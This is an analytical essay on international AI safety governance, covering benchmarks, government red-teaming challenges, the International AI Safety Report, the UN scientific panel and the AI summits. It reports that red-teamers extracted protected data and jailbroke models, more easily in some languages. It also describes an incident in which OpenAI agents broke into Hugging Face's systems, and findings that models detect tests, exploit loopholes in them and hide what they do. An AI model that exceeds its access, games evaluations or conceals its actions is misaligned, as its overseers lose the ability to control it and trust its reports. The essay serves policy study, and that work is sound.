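The benchmark tests a chat system with thousands of prompts across twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy. MLCommons keeps the prompts for the official grade secret so that developers cannot train a system to pass. A set of language models then classifies each answer as violating the rules or not. A system earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1 per cent of its answers violate the rules. The other grades, from "Very Good" down to "Poor", depend on how its rate of violations compares with that of reference models.

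"Good" therefore means roughly as safe as the reference models, and that may not be safe enough for a hospital or a school. The automated grading is another reason for caution, particularly outside English. MLCommons uses a different judge from the network's, so the network's error rates do not apply to it, but a judge that works in English still needs separate checks in Japanese or Telugu.

Industry's involvement helps because companies know how their systems fail and are more likely to use a benchmark they helped to design. But they also have an interest in a test they can do well on.

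### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

Benchmarks can find only the failures their prompts test for. Singapore has tried a more open approach, in which people use their own languages to attack AI systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched its first such challenge in late 2024. Participants from nine Asian countries tested language models for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages.

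IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the latest round, which had more than 80 participants from 14 countries. This time they tried to make seven simulated apps reveal protected data. The countries included China and India, which don't belong to the international network. Partner organisations included Japan's AI safety institute and Concordia AI in China, and the French and South Korean institutes sent observers.

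In its first findings, IMDA reports that simple attempts can extract data from weakly protected apps, that an app may protect its data on one attempt and reveal it on the next, and that protection varies by language. In one comparison, a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but succeeded immediately in Khmer. The comparison involved only one participant and one app, and trying one language may have made the other easier, but the result is consistent with the network's findings on jailbreaking.

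Google and AI Singapore, a national research programme, supported the challenge as model developers. IMDA has not reported that either of them, or any developer in the first round, changed a product afterwards. The agency has promised a full report later in 2026. The apps were simulations, so the participants' successes do not correspond to flaws in a particular product that someone could fix.

### The unpublished US exercise

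In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia testing real products, including Meta's Llama and an avatar generator from Synthesia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that specialises in such events. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, and that they found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use.

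NIST completed a report but never published it. According to The Decoder, several people told *WIRED* that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The sources are anonymous, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive is uncertain. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies was already very difficult under President Biden. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI plan called for much the same kind of testing.

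Company representatives attended, so the companies may have learned of the flaws and fixed them. Other developers with similar systems did not get that chance, and customers could not ask what had changed. The Swiss red-teaming network had the same gap, since its members were to hear first and the public apparently never heard.

A month after the exercise in Virginia, the US institute, part of NIST, did publish the results of its pilot with Britain and Singapore. One difference is that three governments held the pilot results, so none could easily have suppressed them alone. Another is that the results were scores on school maths, which were unlikely to embarrass anyone. Joint testing probably makes publication more likely, but it may also push members to choose tests whose results are comfortable to publish.

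### The "security theater" objection

Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed published research and industry cases and found that organisers of red teaming often left its purpose vague. The organisers also differed widely in what they tested, who did the testing and what happened with the results. Feffer and colleagues consider red teaming useful, but argue that presenting it as the answer to every AI risk comes close to security theatre, meaning a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer.

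The objection applies to these exercises to different degrees.

| Exercise | Who chose the scope | Who saw the results | Reported fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network pilot, 2024 | American, British and Singaporean institutes, with input from other members | The public | Testers corrected their own code |
| Ten-language test, 2025 | Mainly Singapore and Japan | The public, without knowing which model got which score | None by developers |
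| Agent test, 2025 | Mainly Singapore and the UK | The public, without the models' names | None by developers |
| Latest Singapore challenge | IMDA | The public, so far only in summary | None by developers |
| US exercise, 2024 | NIST and Humane Intelligence | Participants, and perhaps the companies | Unknown |

Governments chose the scope of all five, which is better than letting developers decide what their own models are tested on. But the network took most of its prompts from existing datasets, so it also took on the dataset makers' ideas of what counts as harm. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate such datasets and concluded that the field's idea of risk tends to overlook who the user is, the setting in which they use the model and how harm can build up over a conversation. Kenya's ten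 fraud tasks corrected this slightly.

The network disclosed far more than the American exercise did. It published its methods, most of its scores and a long list of its own mistakes. But it withheld which model did worse, the detail a customer would want most. Keeping the models anonymous probably made the tests easier to agree on, but it also removed any public pressure on the developers.

The objection is strongest when it comes to fixes. Vij and colleagues drew up lessons for developers, but the network did not require anyone to act on them. It also warned readers not to treat the results of the ten-language test as evidence of whether a model was fit for release, and no decision about a product depended on the outcome. The testers did change their own methods. After the second test, they used two judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the human graders' main sheet to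 avoid influencing them, though the graders could still consult the verdicts.

As research on how to test, the network's exercises are more than theatre, because their purpose was clear and later tests improved on earlier ones. They give better reasons for trusting the testers than for trusting the models. They come closer to theatre when governments use them to reassure the public. In the announcement of the network's new name, Britain's AI minister said its mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress", and the department called public trust vital to the adoption of AI.

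## Can scientists agree on AI risks when their governments do not?

Scientists from rival countries have agreed on a fair amount about AI risk, largely because they sign as individuals. The United States stayed out of the testing network's agent test and later voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, yet two Americans sit on that panel alongside two Chinese members and a Russian. Scientists agree most easily on what AI systems have already done and what researchers should study next. They still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. None of these bodies can make a developer do anything.

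### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The UK government (2024) published a first version in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

A team of more than 30 people wrote the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the project. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations.

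Twenty-nine countries, including China and Switzerland, made nominations, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The United States did not, but American experts still took part. Several of the writers work at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft.

The writers consider reviewers' comments and adopt them "where appropriate", but no reviewer has a veto, so a government cannot delete a finding it dislikes. This also means that no government has to endorse the text. According to the disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or the governments that supported it. The writers also make no policy recommendations. In practice, the project depends on one government, since Britain's AI Security Institute supplies most of the secretariat.

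The text describes competing views where researchers differ, and each section lists gaps in the evidence. It presents four OECD scenarios for the pace of progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Readers can see where the field is split, but usually not which contributor or country holds which view.

### What the February 2026 edition settles and leaves open

Bengio and colleagues treat several findings as established. One is that testing a model before release has become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Another is that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks, although much of the evidence comes from AI companies' own analyses. They also state that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and that users can remove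 its safeguards more easily.

They report that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the losses or widespread automation could significantly cut employment and wages. They also leave open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability that would help whichever side used it first.

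The findings scientists agree on mostly describe what has already happened, while the open questions require forecasts. Governments must base many decisions on those forecasts, so a shared report can narrow their disagreements without removing them.

### Who has used the report

In July 2025, Switzerland's deputy state secretary for foreign affairs welcomed the report's first edition as a step towards a shared evidence base, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025). Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the second edition. Other scientists also rely on the report, including the UN's panel, which cites it in its own report.

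Praise and citations are weak evidence that the report changed anyone's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues note that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but they don't attribute this to the report.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are track 2 talks where Chinese and Western scientists meet for a few days and issue a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit project, organises them. Participants have included the Turing Award winners Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The IDAIS website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists four meetings.

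| Meeting | Main demand |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines that AI development should not cross, and international cooperation |
| Venice, 2024 | Treating AI safety as a "global public good", and preparing for emergencies |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Action on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend |

*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of participants, lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements and Hinton as a signatory of the second and third. The demand for red lines is the easiest to turn into policy, because an official can ask whether a system has crossed one. It is much harder to say when a government has treated safety as a public good.

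Official decisions are difficult to trace back to these statements, because governments rarely credit outside scientists for a policy and many other people were asking for cooperation at the same time. The dialogues have taken place in China twice, so the Chinese authorities probably at least tolerate them.

The talks' most visible influence is through the people who took part. Bengio went on to lead the Safety Report and co-chair the UN panel. Yao is a senior adviser to the Safety Report and helped to steer the Singapore Consensus. Other informal talks also share people with official science. Scott Singer, one of the Safety Report's writers, convenes track 2 dialogues, according to a page on the report by Singer and Munga (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

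Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to Pugwash, the Cold War meetings of scientists that preceded several arms control treaties. The comparison is flattering, and it comes from an interested party, since Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the meeting in Venice.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has taken on the narrower question of what safety researchers should work on. It brought experts together in April 2025 and again in May 2026, and each meeting led to a report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

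Few other documents have involved so many competitors. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office also contributed, but nobody from the American institute is listed. Everyone contributed as an individual, so the document is not an agreement between the companies.

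The 2025 edition sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building safe systems, and keeping control of them after release. Together these provide defence in depth, where a later layer may catch what an earlier one misses. To stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, researchers would first measure how much it increases an amateur's abilities. Developers would filter dangerous material out of its training data. After release, they would monitor the model's use so they could spot misuse and intervene.

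The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents have shown that prevention is not enough. In the biological example, companies selling synthetic DNA could screen their orders so that a person with dangerous instructions still cannot get the materials.

Casper and Mindermann argue that rivals can agree on such an agenda because sharing safety research gives away little competitive advantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. That exception is large, because several of the agenda's priorities involve testing what a model can do for an attacker, and Bucknall and colleagues warned that governments would not want to share those tests.

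The main follow-up is a companion report on AI agents with ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The organisers published it in July 2026, the month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The report came too late to affect that incident, but limiting access was already an old rule of computer security.

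Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. On child abuse images, they consider the science fairly mature and adoption the main obstacle. More consensus among researchers would therefore help little there.

### How the UN chooses its scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit and more political origins. The General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates apply through an open call, the Secretary-General proposes a list that balances expertise, region and gender, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two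 may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he had picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the applicants, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and keep the information up to date. The Assembly required the UN to make public any donations to the panel, which may come from companies, but not these disclosures. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Her experience is useful to a panel that assesses frontier models, but outsiders should be able to see how the panel handles her employer's interests.

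#### Which states objected

The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that China and Russia voted in favour, as did America's European allies.

The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" and told the UN to stick to its core missions, such as peace and security. The Inquirer adds that she complained that the selection process was opaque and refused to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian states might influence. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who, it said, helped manage a large state-owned bank.

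The panel can only assess evidence, so governments cede no authority over AI to it. The worry about influence is more reasonable, because governments nominate the candidates and vote on the final list. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and decline when they lose the balance between the two. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements. Publishing them would answer part of the American complaint with very little effort.

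### What the panel may say, and what it has said

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments that a safeguard fails but should not tell them which law to pass. The Assembly also excluded military AI from the panel's work, and the panel applies the same limit to chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. It therefore cannot assess some of the uses of AI that rival states fear most.

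The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. A comprehensive report should follow in 2027. The members declare a "broad consensus" and add that none of them has to endorse every point.

Some of the panel's findings are still pointed. It writes that companies largely design the safety tests they are evaluated on, that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety therefore depends largely on "developer goodwill". It also finds little evidence on whether existing governance instruments work, which is true of most of the arrangements governments and companies have set up since 2023.

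The panel can report conflicting evidence clearly. In American jobs with high exposure to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects in different institutional settings, which is plausible, but two studies with different methods are not enough to prove it.

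#### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

On 21 September the UN Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, about the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel writes that the immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

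According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the UN panel distinguishes having the wrong goal from ordinary error. A more capable system makes fewer random mistakes, but if it has the wrong goal, its greater skill at planning can make its behaviour worse.

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Safety Report that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In September, Bengio said that the three conditions for it had been met in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. New evidence explains part of the change, since the Safety Report covered research only up to December 2025. Different definitions explain the rest. The Safety Report counts only cases with no clear way to regain control, whereas the panel counts any situation in which people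 cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. People stopped OpenAI's agents, so that case did not meet the Safety Report's stricter definition.

The members also differ in tone. On the day of the release, The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quoted Barral saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa objected to a debate in which AI either kills everyone or doesn't matter, although in July she had called the risks to "our species" too high. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

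Also on 21 September, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction, in an initiative led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The brief is unlikely to have caused the declaration, since governments normally negotiate such texts in advance. But the two together show why the United States might distrust even an advisory panel. Other governments can use its findings to argue for the international authority that Washington rejects.

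### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In the same resolution, the Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and civil society discuss AI and hear the panel's findings. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next will be in New York in May 2027.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue as the first AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members. Both counts suggest that some members did not attend, although all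 were entitled to.

The written result is a summary by the co-chairs, which states don't have to negotiate line by line. According to CADE, its recurring themes include closing gaps in access to AI, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. Hardly any government would oppose these in public. The harder task comes in 2027, when the co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly may also decide that year whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

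### The case for joint science, and the objections

A shared set of facts is most useful to countries that cannot test frontier models themselves. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Without a common source, their officials would have to rely on what American and Chinese companies tell them. The co-chairs call their report a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec.

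Joint science also keeps rivals in contact when official relations are bad. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* makes this argument for the Dialogue, on the grounds that other avenues for cooperation are shrinking fast. The argument applies better to the scientists' meetings. Three months after the American vote against the panel, experts from American and Chinese companies were drafting research priorities together in Singapore. Such contacts could help in a crisis, but scientists would still have to persuade their own governments to listen.

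Critics can object that people who disagree will agree only on statements too vague to be wrong. This objection is fair for much of the Global Dialogue and for calls to treat safety as a public good. It is less fair for the Safety Report and the UN panel, which have made claims that a company or government could dispute, such as the one about developer goodwill. Readers cannot easily judge how firm the agreement is, because a "broad consensus" could have one dissenter or ten.

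The agreement between these four bodies is also weak evidence because their participants overlap. If all four reach the same conclusion, that is closer to the view of one well-informed group than to four independent confirmations. Bengio has a leading role in the Safety Report, the UN panel and the Singapore Consensus, and has taken part in the dialogues. Two other members of the UN panel are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and several of the Safety Report's writers worked on the Singapore Consensus.

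The more serious objection is that these bodies have no power over developers, so they cannot demand a company's test results or delay a release. One can reply that this is the job of governments, and that scientists with such powers would lose the companies' cooperation and their own independence. I think this reply works only if some government is willing to act.

 Where none is, the panel's finding about developer goodwill remains an accurate description of a problem that nobody is fixing.

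The panel's annual reports can also fall behind the technology. The panel cites research finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. Thematic briefs only partly solve this problem. The brief on the Hugging Face incident came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed it, which is fast for the UN, but developers and governments had already had to decide how to respond.

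## What have the AI summits produced?

Only governments and developers can act on the risks that scientists describe, and since 2023 they have met at four international AI summits. The most concrete promise came in Seoul in 2024, when 16 developers pledged not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. The governments' own declarations contain very few commitments specific enough to break. Even so, the first two summits helped start initiatives that still exist, including the International AI Safety Report and the network of AI safety institutes.

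### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration, and the UK government (2023) stressed that both the United States and China were among them. No attending country is known to have refused, and New Zealand joined a year later.

The declaration's main achievement is a shared description of the danger. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the countries acknowledge that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people fail to control them. The United States and China both signed it, which they probably would not have done a few years earlier.

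The promises are much weaker. The countries "resolve to support" an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and they plan to build domestic policies that reflect the risks. The short text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. Even the promise to act is qualified, since governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They only "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

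The scientific report that Bengio now chairs and the UK's AI Safety Institute both date from the Bletchley summit. The British government announced them in a statement to Parliament, calling the institute the first in the world. The summit declaration mentions neither by name, and Britain could have founded the institute without a summit. The summit mattered more for the report, because the report depends on many countries nominating advisers.

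### Seoul, May 2024: the governments

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). China is not listed among them, and the list alone does not show whether China refused or the hosts never asked.

Ministers made a more specific promise a day later. The UK government reports in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that 27 countries agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. They would decide together when a model's capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, pose a severe risk unless the developer adds safeguards. Common thresholds would have been valuable because without them each company sets its own.

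The network of AI safety institutes followed six months after the Seoul summit. Nine of its ten founding members (all but Kenya) had signed the leaders' declaration there, so the summit probably made the network easier to set up.

### Seoul, May 2024: the companies

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the part of the summits that developers themselves signed. The first 16 signatories were:

- from the United States, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
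- from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- from South Korea, Naver and Samsung Electronics
- Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. The last two are Chinese.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were not on the Swiss Call's list in January 2024, but all four signed in Seoul four months later. Two governments were asking, which must have helped. The request was also easier to accept because each company could write its own policy instead of revealing its weak points.

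Each signatory had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The four late signatories joined in the week before the summit, so the deadline, taken literally, gave them a few days to do so. The full text has eight numbered clauses and is available in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

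| Clause | What the company promises | How much room it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release | Assessment before and during training only "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain them with examples, and check how close a model is | The company sets the thresholds, with input from its government "as appropriate" |
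| III | To explain which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds, including protection against theft of unreleased models | No minimum standard for the safeguards |
| IV | To say what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model if safeguards cannot bring the risk back down | The company judges the remaining risk |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | No amount |
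| VI | To keep to clauses I to V, and assign staff and resources to them | The company decides what is sufficient |
| VII | To publish how it is carrying out the commitments, and share further details with trusted bodies such as its government | It may withhold material that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, if the harm outweighs the public benefit |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders help to assess its risks and its compliance | It only has to say how they are involved "if at all" |

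In clause IV, the most important one, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. That is far more definite than anything governments promised at the same summit, but it depends on clause II, under which each company decides what level of risk counts as intolerable.

Larch, the hypothetical developer whose model could break into hospital networks, sets its threshold at a model that can break in without human help. Its new model succeeds in two of ten attempts. Larch adds a filter, the model then fails all ten attempts, and Larch releases it. By its own reading, Larch has kept clause IV. Yet a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten in a row about 60 per cent of the time. Larch chose the threshold and the number of attempts, and nobody else had to agree that the filter was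 good enough. Larch could also have raised the threshold, since the signatories may change their approach as long as they publish their reasons.

The promise not to *develop* a dangerous model is even harder to apply. A company can test a finished model before releasing it, but before training starts, the company can only predict what the model will be able to do.

In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the commitments carry no legal obligation, are fairly precise and involve almost no delegation. An outsider can tell when a company has published no framework or has left out its thresholds, but would find it much harder to show that a company had released a model it should have held back. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models.

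Under clause II of the pledge, a company's thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" that its home government has joined. So if governments ever agree on thresholds in a treaty, the companies have already said they should follow them. Bengio told reporters in 2024 that voluntary pledges would need regulation alongside them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

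### Paris, February 2025

France called the third meeting the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries signed the final statement, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government objected instead that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

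The signatories wrote more about access to AI, jobs and the environment than about severe risks. They made general promises, such as making AI inclusive and sustainable. A more tangible result was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that France and its partners launched at the summit.

The country with the most frontier developers left the governments' process just as its companies' safety frameworks were due. The companies' pledge still applied, because they had made it in their own names, but their government was now less likely to press them to keep it.

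### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit, which India called the AI Impact Summit, attracted the most signatures. Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’* reports that 86 countries, including the United States, China and Switzerland, and two international organisations signed the declaration, and that the text contains no concrete commitments. The declaration draws attention to several voluntary, non-binding initiatives, especially for pooling countries' research capacity.

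That also means it cannot contain the shared risk thresholds that ministers had promised to work on in Seoul almost two years earlier.

America's return is less of a success than it looks. On the Friday of the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The next day the organisers published the declaration with American support. The United States can consistently hold both positions only if the declaration is not a form of global governance.

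Other leaders wanted more. Guy Parmelin, Switzerland's president, warned against leaving AI to "a monopoly or duopoly" and called on countries such as India, South Korea, France and Switzerland to organise global governance themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, told the news agency AFP that the commitments were "not completely insignificant". He hoped countries would build on them to reach legally binding ones.

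### From safety to action and impact

The summits' subject changed, as their titles show. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". Safety stayed in the texts, but its role changed. At Bletchley Park, governments discussed safety because models might cause a catastrophe. In New Delhi, they treated it mainly as a reason for people to use AI, calling safe and trustworthy AI "essential for building trust and maximising social and economic benefits".

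The case for this change is that more countries take part. A government with no frontier developer and few computing centres has little to contribute to a discussion of risk thresholds, but much to say about languages, jobs and the cost of computing power. The number of signatories rose from 29 at Bletchley Park, counting the EU, to 88 in New Delhi. A narrow summit on frontier safety would leave out most of the countries already absent from the main discussions on AI governance.

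Critics say that the summits promise less as they grow. This is true of the summits since Seoul, where ministers committed to agreeing on thresholds and companies committed to staying below them. It is less true of Bletchley Park, because its declaration already had many escape clauses. The Bletchley summit's reputation probably owes more to the institutions that Britain announced around it than to the declaration.

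Growth may not be the cause either. Larger groups usually settle on vaguer texts, but American policy also changed when the Trump administration took office between Seoul and Paris, and two summits since then are too few to separate the effects. On balance, the criticism is stronger on frontier models than on access to AI. The companies that signed in Seoul are based in fewer than ten countries, and dozens of extra signatures do little to reduce the risk from those companies' models if the text requires no action. On access, the broader summits are an improvement because the countries that lack it now take part.

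### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. The Swiss government settled the main points of the summit in August 2026, as described in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026).

- **Motto:** "Bridging Innovation and Trust"
- **Priorities:** AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI
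- **Cost of the main event:** about 6 million Swiss francs
- **Delegate in charge:** Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025

Both priorities are broad enough to include almost anything, partly so that the programme can respond to new developments, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. When the government first offered to host, in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2025), it also wanted to highlight international law and fundamental rights, but neither is named in the two priorities.

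Switzerland will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI rather than heads of state and government. Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* reports that the government dropped a leaders' meeting to save money. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of the summit, presented the choice as a way to have "concrete" discussions, according to Cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). Both explanations may be true, and the choice need not weaken the result, since ministers made the agreement in Seoul to work on thresholds.

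Companies will pay part of the summit's costs. The government has ruled that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. That is the right rule, but outsiders can check compliance only if the organisers publish who paid and how much.

Rösti described his aims at an industry forum in Bern in September 2026. He wants a joint declaration that the United Arab Emirates, the host in 2028, can develop further, as Blick reports in *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). He prefers minimal regulation and would leave most guidelines on trustworthy AI to companies. According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), his most important goal for the summit is to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. That goal gives him a reason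 not to demand much of AI companies.

### What participants and parliament want from Geneva

The best evidence of what people want from the summit comes from a consultation in spring 2026. GenAI Zürich, which runs an AI conference, and the ICT4Peace Foundation, which works on technology and conflict, held an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April and collected 55 written submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, 2026) summarises the results.

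Participants were frustrated with summits that end with principles but no implementation. They asked for things people could use afterwards, such as templates for audits and transparency reports, governance toolkits, and help for small companies that want to adopt AI. Several submissions proposed that Switzerland present "proof of implementation" instead of only hosting a debate. Many also wanted countries to make their methods for classifying risks and evaluating safety compatible, which is close to what the institutes' network already does.

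One of the two most prominent subjects was digital infrastructure that countries can trust and control, including open models. The other was the effect of AI on security, humanitarian law and human rights, particularly in war. Severe risks from frontier models, the original reason for the summits, were less prominent. Some roundtable participants wanted less "risk rhetoric" and more attention to resilience.

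GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace conclude that the summit should be a platform that helps people put trustworthy AI into practice, "not a universal treaty process". They recommend a few reusable products and a credible way to follow up on them.

The organisers acknowledge that this was not a representative survey. They chose who came to the roundtable, and the people who sent submissions were self-selected. Two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate. The questions were also leading. One asked about Switzerland's strengths and offered "pragmatic dialogue" and a "pragmatic and agile approach" as examples, and participants then praised Swiss pragmatism. The organisers present the rejection of a treaty process as their own conclusion and don't report how many participants shared it. The consultation therefore shows that a group of interested people, many of them close to Swiss institutions, would like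 practical tools, but it cannot show that governments or the public would oppose a treaty.

Tools also need someone to maintain them. The Swiss red-teaming network, for example, has never published the database it promised. The organisers' request for a follow-up mechanism is therefore at least as important as their list of products.

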